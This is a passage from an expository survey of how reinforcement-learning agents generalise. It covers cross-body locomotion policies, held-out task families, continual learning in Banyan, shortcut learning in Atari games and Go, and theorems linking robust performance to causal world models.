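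In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) applied this approach to robots with different bodies. They trained a single policy on about 100,000 randomly generated robots with two or four legs, some on wheels. The policy receives no description of the robot's body. It keeps its memory when the robot falls and starts again, and a six-layer version can draw on about 18 seconds of experience. They tested the policy in simulation on ten existing robot designs it had not trained on, scoring from 0 to 1 how far each robot got towards a random goal. The policy averaged 0.96, or 0.98 after five seconds of practice, close to the 0.99 of policies trained on each robot individually. On one two-legged robot without ankles, practice raised the score from 0.87 to 0.96.

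The policy also improved with practice in a test of extrapolation, in which Liu and colleagues doubled the ranges of the simulated physics. A policy with an ordinary recurrent memory averaged only 0.37 on the ten robots, in line with AdA's results. Another, which received an exact description of the body but had a short memory, averaged 0.78. *LocoFormer* is therefore evidence that long memory helps, though this last policy differed in both its memory length and the information it received about the body.

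The tests on real robots are more dramatic but harder to assess, because Liu and colleagues give no success rates. When they locked the wheels of a rolling robot, it began to walk, and it went back to rolling when they released the wheels. Training had included both wheeled and legged robots, so the robot may have switched between two familiar ways of moving. Locking a four-legged robot's knee was a better test, because it left the robot with three usable legs, a kind of body outside the training range. The robot tipped forward at first, but within two or three seconds it learned to shift its weight and walk.

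A policy can also control an unfamiliar body without having to infer anything about it, if it is given a description of that body. In *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025), a policy trained on 817 simulated bodies was given technical descriptions of two real robots it had not trained on, and it controlled both. It did less well on the humanoid than on the four-legged robot.

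Few results of this kind have been thoroughly checked. He and Xu graded one main claim about transfer in each of 185 papers on robot learning. Only 15 claims had both a controlled comparison and a measure of how much the results varied, and He and Xu found no independent replication of any of them. They selected the papers themselves, so these figures may not hold for the whole field.

### Whole families of tasks held out

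Leaving entire families of tasks out of training is a stricter test than using new combinations. In Meta-World, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm, an agent trains on ten families in the ML10 version or 45 in ML45, and in each case is then tested on five others.

*METTA* (Najar, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of over 50 per cent on the held-out task families, up to about 40 percentage points higher than the methods it was compared with. The agent's memory is a small network that keeps learning during an episode. Switching off this learning made little difference on ML10, where the agent can see the goal and mainly has to identify the task family, but a large difference in a maze with rare rewards and a pushing task with a hidden goal, where the agent had to gather the missing information by acting.

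The ML10 result therefore looks more like recognition than learning. Najar and colleagues also found that METTA's internal representations of the new tasks were close to those of related training tasks. They interpret this as generalisation beyond memorisation, but it would also fit an agent that treats a new task as a variant of the most similar task it already knows.

In *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning*, Nakhaei, Luck and colleagues (2026) trained agents on recorded data. They found that entirely new Meta-World environments remained difficult for every method they tried, though more varied training environments helped. In most of the experiments where they separated the sources of error, the largest source was the agent's failure to identify its task correctly.

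### Three kinds of diversity in Banyan

Except for METTA's small memory network, training in all these experiments ended before the test began. In *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning*, Seth, Shah and colleagues (2026) asked whether diverse training also helps an agent whose weights keep changing. They built Banyan, a grid world in which the agent combines and transforms objects to make a goal object. The agent sees the whole grid and the goal object, but not the recipe. It fails if it combines the wrong objects and uses up one it needs.

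The experimenters can vary three things independently:

- The *layout* is the arrangement of walls and objects, which determines how the agent has to move.
- The *topology* is the shape of the recipe, meaning how many steps it has and which of them depend on which others.
- The *object assignment* determines which objects fill the places in the recipe. Changing it leaves the order of the steps alone.

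In Banyan, two given objects interact the same way in every task, so an agent can store the rules permanently in its weights. AdA has to work out the rules in every new task, because each task in its version of XLand has its own.

Let $S_{\text{end}}(d_{i-1})$ be the agent's success rate at the end of training on one task distribution, and $S_{\text{start}}(d_i)$ its success rate at the start of the next. The *transfer gap* is

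$$\Delta_i=S_{\text{start}}(d_i)-S_{\text{end}}(d_{i-1}).$$

If success falls from 80 to 30 per cent when the tasks change, the gap is −0.5. A gap of zero means the agent's success rate did not fall. Like the generalisation gap, this measure has to be read together with the success rates.

Seth and colleagues first trained agents on one distribution and then on another that differed in one of the three respects. With two quite different learning algorithms, the gap approached zero as they added layouts, topologies or object assignments to the first distribution. More topologies also helped the agents retain their performance on the first distribution after training on the second, but more layouts or object assignments had no visible effect on retention. Seth and colleagues attribute this difference to each topology needing its own order of steps. In a separate environment, where the agent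 moved objects by bumping into them, increasing the number of training recipes from one to 1,000 reduced the loss from about 0.95 to about 0.5, so transfer was still far from complete.

### Ten distributions in a row

The benefit did not accumulate when Seth and colleagues trained agents on ten distributions, one after another, varying the number of layouts and topologies together. With 16 of each, success at the end of training on a distribution rose from about 69 per cent on the first to 94 per cent on the tenth. With 256 of each, success hardly fell when the distribution changed, but success at the end of training was about 79 per cent on the third distribution and only 81 per cent on the tenth. Between these two settings, each increase in diversity lowered the final success rate.

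The highly diverse agents were still learning something. Their success on the first distribution rose from about 77 per cent to 93 per cent by the end of the sequence, without any further training on it. Seth and colleagues conclude that the agents kept learning what the distributions had in common, but not what was specific to each new one. A lack of time to learn so many tasks doesn't easily explain why the agents ended up better at tasks they had not practised for nine phases than at those they had just been practising. Seth and colleagues suggest that the features a network learns first may bias everything it learns later, but they have not tested this.

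None of the remedies they tested restored steady improvement. They tried larger networks, a transformer memory, replay of earlier tasks, a separate output layer for each distribution and a method designed to keep networks trainable. The same pattern appeared in Kinetix, a two-dimensional physics game with millions of generated tasks. They tried each remedy on its own, so a combination might still work. Most of the results on long sequences come from only three training runs per setting.

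### Why continued learning is a different ability

When an episode ends, AdA loses everything it has learned about the task, so it has to start experimenting again if the same task returns, however often it has solved it before. To keep what it has learned, it would have to change its weights, and its training never tested how well it could do that. Training favours weights that lead to improvement within an episode, regardless of how easily further training could improve those weights. An agent can therefore adapt extremely well in context and still be poor at continued learning.

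The two abilities also suit different kinds of information. Memory is the better place for a rule that holds in only one task, because writing it into the weights would interfere with the next task. Rules that hold in every task belong in the weights, because memory is limited and rediscovering them takes time.

Diverse training can still be a good starting point for further learning. Stooke and colleagues found that 100 million steps of extra training on a single new task, about 30 minutes of computing, greatly improved their XLand agent, while agents trained from scratch often failed completely. Like the first Banyan experiment, this test involved only one change of task. The Banyan results suggest that the benefit may not last through a long series of changes, although Seth and colleagues did not test agents like AdA, which discover new rules in every task.

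METTA falls between the two abilities because part of its memory consists of weights that change during a test. But those weights return to their starting values at the beginning of each episode, and only short summaries pass from one episode to the next within the same task. Its learning is therefore as temporary as AdA's.

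## Right behaviour for the wrong reason: shortcuts

AdA trained on billions of tasks, but most game-playing agents train on a single game whose rules, colours and opponents never change. Such an agent can score very highly by relying on a *shortcut*, a cue that coincides with success in training, though success doesn't depend on it. Success that relies on a shortcut is called *brittle specialisation*. For example, the maze policy that turns right after counting five runs scores perfectly as long as the food moves on schedule.

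A low score on a changed game may reflect brittle specialisation, but it may also mean that the agent never had the skill or that the changed game is harder. An agent that never had the skill also does badly on the original game, and a harder game lowers a skilled player's score too. To show that an agent relies on a shortcut, an experimenter therefore needs a high score on the original game and a change that breaks the cue without making the game harder.

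### How a shortcut forms in Pong

In the Atari game Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and a player scores when the other misses. The agent controls one paddle and the game's own program controls the other, moving it down when the ball is below it and up when the ball is above. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, describe the shortcut that this rule makes possible:

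1. The opponent's paddle follows the ball, so the two are usually at nearly the same height.
2. To return the ball, the agent has to work out how high it is. It can use the ball itself or the opponent's paddle.
3. Training rewards points, however the agent finds the ball, so it can strengthen the network's response to either cue.
4. The opponent never stops following the ball, so the agent seldom loses a point by relying on the paddle.

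A simple formula shows why training does not correct this. Suppose the agent estimates the ball's height as a weighted average, $\hat y=w\,y_{\text{ball}}+(1-w)\,y_{\text{opp}}$. Its error is then

$$\hat y-y_{\text{ball}}=(1-w)\,(y_{\text{opp}}-y_{\text{ball}}).$$

In training, the opponent's paddle is always close to the ball's height, so the last bracket is small and so is the error, whatever the value of $w$. If the paddle stops 40 pixels away from the ball's height, an agent with $w=1$ still finds the ball, while one with $w=0$ is wrong by 40 pixels.

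Delfosse and colleagues tested this by making the opponent stand still whenever the ball was flying towards the agent. The ball moved as before, and the opponent was if anything weaker. Yet the score of an agent trained with PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, fell from 18 to −15, on a scale that runs from −21 to 21 in Pong. Maps of which parts of the picture influenced such an agent had highlighted the ball and both paddles, so an observer could easily have believed that the agent was tracking the ball.

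Not every agent relied on the shortcut so heavily. One trained with another algorithm, IMPALA, fell only from 9 to 6.

### Habits that make a cue reliable

In Pong, the game's designers created the misleading correlation, but an agent can also create one through its own behaviour. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) calls this *policy confounding*. Its main example is a T-maze in which the agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and has to reach the goal of the same colour at the far end. The agent can always observe its location, but it sees the signal only once, so it has to remember the colour.

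A trained agent goes up at the start if the signal is green and down if it is purple, then follows that row to the goal. Once it is in a row, its location reveals what the signal was, so it no longer needs to remember the signal, and its network may stop using it. Suppose the experimenters then cover the middle of the maze with ice, so that the agent slips from one row to the other. If the agent chooses its goal by location alone, it will go to the wrong one.

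Suau and colleagues define the phenomenon by comparing what the agent observes with what would happen if someone intervened. Let $\Phi(s)$ be the part of the history $s$ that the agent's network still uses. Policy $\pi$ confounds this representation if, for some action $a$,

$$R^{\pi}(\Phi(s),a)\neq R^{\pi}(\mathrm{do}(\Phi(s)),a),$$

or if the same mismatch occurs in the predicted next state. The left side is the reward that follows $\Phi(s)$ when the agent behaves as usual. The right side considers every history compatible with $\Phi(s)$, including those the agent never produces. An agent that reaches the green goal by its usual route always earns $+1$. If someone simply put it there, it would earn $+1$ or $-1$, depending on the signal.

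In the experiments, PPO agents at first improved on both the normal and the icy maze, but their scores on the icy maze fell once they settled on preferred routes. Further training made them more brittle, even though every path the ice forced them to take was also possible in the original maze. *Breaking Habits* (2025) distinguishes this failure on unfamiliar paths from the broader problem of coping with new rewards, observations or dynamics.

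More varied experience helped. Agents trained with DQN, an algorithm that reuses stored experience, did well on both mazes when the store held 100,000 steps, because the store still contained behaviour from earlier policies. With only the latest 10,000 steps, they developed the same habit as the PPO agents. Replacing 20 per cent of a PPO agent's actions with random ones also prevented the decline. But random actions were not enough in another environment, where the agent had to collect a key before opening a door. It learned to treat being near the door as a sign that it already had the key.

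These environments are tiny, and Suau and colleagues did not measure how common the problem is in realistic ones. But they cite earlier agents that based their actions on a timer, their own posture or their previous moves, all of which can indicate how far a familiar episode has progressed.

### Testing agents on easier games

In 2018, Farebrother and colleagues found that DQN agents did poorly on harder versions of the Atari games they were trained on. This result is ambiguous because people also do worse when a game gets harder. Delfosse and colleagues therefore looked for changes that should not lower human scores.

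The HackAtari software changes values in the emulated console's memory while a game is running. It offers more than 224 variations of over 33 games. The main experiment used 32 variations of 17 games, including recoloured objects, stationary enemies and rearranged levels. Six kinds of agent played from the screen image, while several others received the positions or outlines of objects that a separate program had extracted. Most of the agents had trained on 200 million frames of the original game, or about 39 days of continuous play.

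Delfosse and colleagues also recruited people online and kept the results of 128 of them. Each person practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes with scores recorded, and then played one variation of it for 15 minutes. The researchers chose variations on which most agents did worse but on which they expected people to do at least as well, so such changes probably harm agents' performance less often than these 15 games suggest. The table shows some of the scores, with the original game first and the changed game second.

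| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent often stands still | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turn red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Frostbite: ice floes aligned and still | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
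| Space Invaders: shields moved three pixels | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

To compare games with different scoring, the researchers subtracted the score $R$ of a player that acts at random from each score $M$:

$$PC=\frac{(M_{\text{changed}}-R_{\text{changed}})-(M_{\text{original}}-R_{\text{original}})}{|M_{\text{original}}-R_{\text{original}}|}.$$

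A value of −100 per cent means the agent does no better than random play on the changed game. In Pong, where random play scores about −20.6 in both versions, PPO's change is −85 per cent and people's is +55 per cent. These percentages don't show that people were much worse than PPO at ordinary Pong and only slightly better than it at the changed version.

People's scores rose in 13 of the 15 games, while every kind of agent performed worse over the full set of variations. IMPALA's scores dropped by more than half in 10 of the 15 games. Its average on the changed games still stayed above expert human level, partly because its scores in some games were so high to begin with. In Space Invaders, it scored about five times as much as an expert even after the change. The average was an interquartile mean, which leaves out the top and bottom quarters of the results, so it can exclude complete failures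 such as IMPALA's zeros in Kangaroo and Frostbite.

Agents that received information about objects generally coped better, especially with new colours. SCoBots, which choose actions with decision trees based on the properties of objects, had the smallest overall loss, about 20 per cent. However, some object-based agents started from lower scores. Two of them scored only 38 and 21 in Breakout, and kept those scores when the paddle and ball turned red.

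### Which failures reveal a shortcut

The evidence that an agent uses a shortcut is strongest when the experimenter changes only one cue. The Pong test and some of the colour changes meet this condition. After a colour change in River Raid, a shooting game, PPO's score fell from 16,186 to 368, well below the 1,476 scored by random play. The score of an agent that received the outlines of objects fell only from 7,948 to 7,638. The game had not become harder, so the PPO agent must have relied on the colours.

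Other variations change what earns points. In Kangaroo, the player scores by punching enemies, collecting fruit and reaching a baby kangaroo. Delfosse and colleagues note that the agents prioritise fighting enemies over rescuing the baby. Removing the enemies removes the points for punching them, so an agent that scores zero may be carrying out a strategy that the original game rewarded very well, rather than misreading the screen.

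The new maze in Ms. Pac-Man does not meet Delfosse and colleagues' definition of a simplification, because people's scores fell too. The researchers suggest that the players were tired or had learned routes that did not work in the new maze. If the routes were the cause, the players had also overfitted, though much less than the agents.

Small details of a change can also reverse its effect. In Freeway, a chicken has to cross a busy road. PPO's score fell to 8 when all the cars stopped, but rose from 31 to 39 when they stopped at the edge. The agent could evidently cross a road without moving traffic, so its failure in the first variation probably had to do with where the cars stood.

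### Does the study support its title?

In a footnote to their title, Delfosse and colleagues say they use "intelligence" to mean only the ability to adapt to simplified versions of a task. Even for this ability, the agents and the people took different tests.

Each agent had trained on one fixed game. It saw only the last four frames, so it could not remember what had happened a minute before, and its weights did not change during the test. Its training had never rewarded it for noticing and responding to a change of rules. The study therefore measured whether a policy fitted to one game also happened to work in another. AdA, which had memory and was trained to use it, shows that reinforcement learning can produce agents that adapt.

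The people, by contrast, had a lifetime of other experience and could change their strategy throughout the 15 minutes. They always played the changed game last, so some of their improvement may have come from practice. They may have known what to expect, since the paper's sample instructions for Freeway state that all cars are stopped. The comparison would have been closer if the agents had had memory or some further training on the changed game, and if people had played the two versions in varying order.

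The PPO agent's collapse does support the narrower conclusion that an agent can play Pong very well without being able to follow the ball. An observer might assume otherwise, because a person with the same score almost certainly can follow it. No test on the original game would have revealed that mistake.

### Follow-up studies in 2026

Much of the follow-up work comes from overlapping teams in Darmstadt, so it is not fully independent. In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rebuilt many of the Atari games in new code that lets researchers change the rules directly. They trained PPO agents on 15 of these games and again found lower scores on most of the modified versions, including simplified ones and ones that changed only how objects looked. They acknowledge that some modifications alter the objective, the difficulty or the best strategy, which makes the comparison ambiguous,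 and they recommend reporting changes to appearance, dynamics and reward separately.

A second follow-up found much smaller losses for an agent that played from pixels. In *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026) tested agents on ten HackAtari variations, only some of which had appeared in the 2025 experiment. The pixel-based PPO agent lost 7 per cent, while two agents given objects' on-screen positions lost 30 and 62 per cent. The size of the loss therefore depends heavily on which variations researchers choose, and information about objects does not always help.

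Derstroff and colleagues attribute the object-based agents' losses to the use of absolute screen coordinates. An agent that has learned to collect a pot to its right in one row has to learn the same response again in every other row. They replaced each object's position $p_i$ with its position relative to the player, $p_i-p_{\text{player}}$. If the whole scene shifts by $b$, the relative position stays the same:

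$$(p_i+b)-(p_{\text{player}}+b)=p_i-p_{\text{player}}.$$

With relative positions, the two agents lost only 4 and 7 per cent on the variations. When the researchers shifted the whole picture, these agents lost at most 5 per cent, while the pixel-based agent lost 88 per cent.

This remedy works because the designers built in the assumption that absolute position does not matter. It also depends on choosing the right reference point. In a game of tag, an agent averaged 22.4 catches when positions were given relative to the player but only 1.4 when they were given relative to a fixed landmark.

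### What further training can fix

More varied training can reduce brittleness without such advance knowledge. In *Dynamic Context Scheduling*, Mráz and Biedenkapp (2026) changed the simulated physics during each training episode, then tested agents under fixed physics inside and outside the training range. In a driving task with a shifting load, agents that could not observe the load's position scored about 592 when trained with the best schedule of changes, compared with 104 when trained with the load fixed throughout each episode. On a pole-balancing task the gain was smaller, from 410 to 463. These results favour the new method somewhat, because they compare the best of many schedules with ordinary training.

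Training against known failures has been less successful in the board game Go. KataGo, a program that plays far better than any human, learned mainly from games against itself. Researchers trained an opponent that beat a 2022 version in 97 per cent of games by steering it into unusual positions, which amateurs can easily learn to handle. KataGo's developer then added such positions to its training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports that the retrained program no longer lost to the original opponent. But a newly trained opponent won 91 per cent of its games against the version from December 2023, and another won 56 per cent against the version from May 2024, even when KataGo searched very deeply before each move.

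Tseng and colleagues also trained a copy of KataGo and an opponent in turns against each other for nine rounds. KataGo's final version usually beat the opponents from earlier rounds, but a new opponent still won 81 per cent of its games against it after training with less than 5 per cent as much computing. Most of the new opponents exploited variants of the same weakness, so KataGo had learned to handle particular positions without learning what they had in common.

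These opponents had trained specifically to find KataGo's mistakes, so the Go results show the program's worst performance. Its ordinary play remained superhuman. A program with a different type of neural network had the same weakness, which led Tseng and colleagues to suspect that self-play training was the cause. A program that plays only against itself rarely meets positions that neither side would choose, so it can go on misjudging them.

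## Whether adaptation requires a model of the world

An agent that tracks the ball in Pong can make the same moves as one that tracks the opponent's paddle, so the difference between them must be internal. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described an extreme case, a machine that holds an hour's typed conversation by looking up its replies. Its programmers have written out every sensible conversation of that length. Whatever the human types, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and types the next line from it. The machine converses as sensibly as its programmers would, but Block argued that all the intelligence is theirs. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the agent produces it.

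A lookup table can also produce adaptive behaviour. A maze robot could have a table with one row for every possible series of results, each row containing the next turn. With two possible results per run, ten runs need $1+2+\dots+2^9=1{,}023$ rows. The robot would follow the food from arm to arm exactly as it would if it used a rule, so no finite set of tests can rule out a table, as Kim and Kim accept.

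Block needed his machine to be possible only in principle, and he accepted that nobody could build it. But size matters a great deal for a real agent, and a hundred runs in the maze already need a table of about $10^{30}$ rows. Training can also fill in only the rows for histories that occur during training. An agent that also does well on other histories, as AdA did, must contain something much shorter than a table.

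A short rule need not be a *world model*, an internal representation that predicts what follows from actions. For example, the rule "return to the last arm if it held food, otherwise try the other one" predicts nothing. A controller that always does the same thing can meet the conditions of Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem, a 1970 result often cited as proof that every good controller of a system must model it. More recent theorems start from how well an agent performs over a wide range of situations.

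### Regret

These theorems measure performance by regret, the shortfall from the best possible score that also guided the choice of AdA's training tasks. In symbols, it is

$$\delta=\mathbb{E}^{\pi^*}[U]-\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U],$$

where $U$ is the score, $\pi$ the agent's policy and $\pi^*$ the best policy. Suppose the right arm holds food on 80 per cent of visits and the left arm on 20 per cent. A robot that goes right nine times out of ten finds food on 74 per cent of runs, so its regret is 0.06. A *regret bound* is a limit that the agent's regret never exceeds in any of a given set of situations. Low regret in one maze requires very little of an agent, but low regret in thousands of different situations may require a lot.

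### Adapting to every shift

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, prove that an agent with low regret under a large enough set of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. A causal model consists of a graph with arrows from causes to effects, and the probability of each variable given its direct causes. Unlike a record of correlations, it predicts what happens when someone intervenes. The theorem has four main premises:

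- The agent makes one decision, which does not affect the variables that determine its score. Labelling a picture fits this description, but walking through a maze does not.
- Each variable has a finite number of values, and the best decision depends on how probable those values are.
- The agent's regret stays within $\delta$ under every *local intervention* on any variable, and under every mixture of such interventions. A local intervention changes a variable without regard to the others, for example by fixing or reversing its value. A mixture applies one intervention with probability $q$ and another the rest of the time.
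- The agent knows which shift has occurred.

For almost all such tasks, an observer who knows how the agent is scored can then work out, from its decisions alone, the causal graph and probabilities of all the variables that influence the score. The graph and probabilities are exact if $\delta$ is zero, and for small $\delta$ the error grows in proportion to $\delta$. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as a variable that changes the spread of the score but not its average.

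A small example shows how the proof works. In a maze, a light is on in half the runs. Food is on the right in 80 per cent of runs with the light on and 30 per cent of runs with it off. The light may influence where the food goes or only indicate where it already is, and the records look the same either way. A robot that can see neither the light nor the food chooses an arm of the maze and scores 1 if it finds food.

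With probability $q$, the experimenter forces the light on and leaves the food alone. Otherwise the experimenter forces the light on and also puts the food on the left. Let $p$ be the probability of food on the right when someone forces the light on. Going right then pays $qp$ on average and going left pays $1-qp$, so the best choice changes from left to right at

$$q=\frac{1}{2p}.$$

If the light influences the food, $p$ is 0.8 and the robot should switch at $q=0.625$. If the light only indicates the food's position, forcing it on leaves the food on the right in 55 per cent of runs, and the robot should switch at about 0.91. The observer can therefore work out $p$ from the switching point and tell whether the light is a cause. A robot with a regret of up to 0.05 could switch anywhere between 0.594 and 0.656 in the first case, so the observer's estimate of $p$ would lie between 0.76 and 0.84.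 The full proof applies this method to one variable after another, working back from the score to its more distant causes.

Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find low-regret decisions under these shifts. Adapting to all of them therefore requires the same information as knowing the causal model. However, the agent need not have all this information when training ends. If it collects data after each shift, the theorem requires only that the training data and the new data together determine the model. An agent like AdA, which experiments in each new world, could learn much of what it needs there.

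The restriction to decisions that leave the environment unchanged excludes most of the agents in earlier sections. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions affect their environment.

### Robustness to only a few shifts

The conclusion depends heavily on how many shifts the agent must adapt to. If nobody forces the light on or off, the robot can do well without knowing whether the light is a cause. Richens and Everitt expect agents that are robust to fewer shifts to have some causal knowledge, but they do not work out how much.

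In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) partly answer this question for an agent that has to find out for itself which environment it is in. They prove that if two environments require different actions in the same state, an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must have different memories when it reaches that state. Suppose a robot enters a maze where a signal near the start shows which arm holds food, and the fork always looks the same. If the robot takes the wrong arm in 10 per cent of runs in each environment, the theorem implies that an observer who could read its memory at the fork would identify the environment at least 90 per cent of the time (ignoring any discount on later rewards).

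The required memory could be a single yes-or-no value, which a behavioural switch also has. Yamin and colleagues state that telling environments apart does not amount to a full model of how they work. To recover such a model from memory, they must also assume that the memory is sufficient to predict the value of actions for a rich set of additional goals. Their theorem also compares the agent with one suited to its environment from the start, so any reward lost during exploration counts as regret. The theorem therefore applies only where the agent can find out which environment it is in without losing much reward.

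### Reaching many goals in one environment

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider new goals instead of new environments. Their environment has a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and the agent sees its state exactly. The probabilities of moving between states never change. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals to achieve in order, or a choice between several such sequences, and its depth is the length of the longest sequence. For every goal of depth at most $n$, the agent's probability of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible, so $\delta$ is a relative form of regret. If the best agent would succeed 80 per cent of the time and $\delta$ is 0.25, this agent must succeed at least 60 per cent of the time.

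Let $P$ be the true probability that an action in one state leads to another. From the agent's choices alone, an observer can calculate an estimate $\hat P$ that satisfies

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

In the proof, the agent bets on how its environment will behave. Suppose pulling a lever opens a door with probability 0.7. The agent has to pull it ten times, returning to the lever after each pull. Before it starts, it presses a red or a blue button. Red succeeds if the door opens at most $r$ times, and blue succeeds if it opens more than $r$ times. Blue succeeds 65 per cent of the time for $r=6$, and red succeeds 62 per cent of the time for $r=7$, so the best agent switches from blue to red at $r=7$. An observer can infer from this switch that the lever's probability is between about 0.65 and 0.74. With 100 pulls and a switch at $r=70$, the range narrows to between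 about 0.694 and 0.704.

An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, which makes the estimate less precise. Each pull adds two sub-goals and the button adds one, so ten pulls give a depth of 21 and a hundred give 201. With $\delta=0.1$, the formula gives a maximum error of about 0.15 for ten pulls and 0.05 for a hundred.

Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal agent need not have a model of the world if it only pursues goals that it has to achieve with its next action. For example, an agent that has one pull to open a door only has to know which of two levers is more likely to work. It makes the same choice whether the levers' probabilities of opening the door are 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.02 and 0.01, so its choices don't usefully narrow down either probability.

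Richens and colleagues tested the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's premise. The average error of the recovered model still fell at about the rate in the formula as the agents learned to reach deeper goals.

Adapting to new environments requires more knowledge than reaching new goals does. In the maze with the light, an agent can reach any goal if it knows how often each combination of light and food follows each action. It doesn't have to know whether the light influences the food, because that matters only when someone interferes with one of them. The 2025 theorem assumes that the environment never changes, so it applies only to adapting to new goals.

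### Extensions in 2026

The 2025 proof assumes that the agent never chooses at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes this assumption, provided $\delta$ is below one half. The limit makes sense because an agent that tosses a coin to choose between red and blue always achieves at least half the best possible success rate, without knowing how often the lever works. Cifuentes also shows that the agent need only handle goals that offer a choice between two sequences.

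Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaces the requirement of low regret on every goal with low average regret. If one bet succeeds with probability $\tfrac12+m$ and the other with probability $\tfrac12-m$, an agent that chooses the wrong one with probability $w$ has a relative regret of

$$\delta=w\,\frac{4m}{1+2m}.$$

When the odds are 80 to 20, an agent that always chooses wrongly succeeds 75 per cent less often than it could, but when they are 51 to 49, it succeeds only 4 per cent less often. An agent with low average regret must therefore distinguish clear cases, but it can get close ones wrong.

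Part of the environment may also be hidden, as when a robot at the fork cannot see the food. Cifuentes extends the recovery of a model to hidden states, though Nayebi points out that the goals there are still fully observed. Nayebi shows that when states are hidden, the agent's memory must distinguish histories whose likely futures differ in ways that the tasks test. These distinctions do not generally reveal the underlying probabilities. Nayebi acknowledges that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. An agent's performance on a narrow set of tasks is therefore weak evidence about what it has learned of the rest of its environment.

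None of these theorems excludes Block's table. If someone recorded a successful agent's button presses for every value of $r$ in a table, an observer could extract the lever's probability from the table just as well as from the agent. The theorems show what information a policy must contain, and Richens and colleagues warn that their result does not show that an agent uses its world model to plan. Low regret on many untrained goals makes a table implausible in a trained agent, but this is because of practical limits on size and training, which the theorems do not address.

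### Habits that look like planning

Psychologists have a similar difficulty with people and animals. They distinguish *model-based* choice, in which the subject predicts the consequences of each action, from *model-free* choice, in which the subject repeats actions that were rewarded. They often use the two-step task to tell these apart. On each trial the subject chooses action A or B. A usually leads to state a and B to state b, but sometimes A leads to b and B to a. Each state then gives a reward with a probability that changes over time.

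A simple model-free learner and a planner respond differently when they choose A, land in b by a rare transition and get a reward. The model-free learner repeats A because A was just rewarded. The planner chooses B because B usually leads to b. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, simulated a third kind of agent that makes the planner's choice without predicting anything. It treats the place where it last received or missed a reward as a cue, and learns which action to take after each cue. The table shows what each agent tends to choose after A.

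| Result of choosing A | Simple learner | Planner | Habit based on the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward in a | A | A | A |
| Reward in b | A | B | B |
| No reward in a | B | B | B |
| No reward in b | B | A | A |

In Akam and colleagues' simplified version, the usual transitions occurred 80 per cent of the time. One state gave a reward on 80 per cent of visits and the other on 20 per cent, and these rates swapped from time to time. The simple learner received rewards on 59 per cent of trials and the planner on 65 per cent. The habit's expected rate between swaps is about 61 per cent. A more sophisticated agent used Bayes' rule to track which state was better, and always took the same action when a given state was better. Its performance did not differ significantly from the planner's.

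Statistical analysis could still separate these agents. The simple habit depended only on the previous trial, whereas the planner took account of several. The agent that tracked the better state resembled the planner much more closely. Even so, when Akam and colleagues fitted models of both to long records of choices, the model of the agent that had made the choices fitted best. This method works only if the experimenter has thought of the right alternative.

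Changing the task makes the answer clearer. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a version in which the transitions occasionally reverse, so that A usually leads to b. A planner can adapt by updating its predictions. The fixed habit still chooses B after a reward in b, which is now usually wrong, so its expected reward rate in the simplified task falls from about 61 to 39 per cent.

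These habits do not contradict the theorems, because the original task requires very few adaptations. An agent can make all of them with a belief about which state is better and a fixed response to that belief. The fact that A usually leads to a is built into the response, so the agent cannot revise it separately when it stops being true.

### Models that do not help

An agent can also have a world model and fail to adapt. van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, developed a test of this called Local Change Adaptation, or LoCA. The environment has two exits at opposite ends, and the test has three phases:

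1. The first exit pays 4 and the second pays 2. The agent trains until it has learned to head for the first exit from almost everywhere.
2. The payment at the first exit falls to 1. The agent now starts every episode near that exit, behind a one-way passage, so it experiences the change but cannot revisit the rest of the environment.
3. The agent can start anywhere again. The experimenters test whether it now heads for the second exit, and if not, how much more training it needs.

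A planner with an accurate model should pass the test at once, because it already knows the way to the second exit and has learned that the first gives less reward. A model-free learner needs new experience to discover that its old route is no longer the best.

In a small grid world, an agent that learned a model and planned thoroughly with it needed no extra training in the third phase, even when the experimenters slowed its model learning. LoCA regret measures training steps weighted by the share of test episodes the agent failed. The model-free method Sarsa had a regret of about 15,000. An agent with the same kind of model as the first agent, but that updated the value of only its current state at each step, had a regret of about 1,700.

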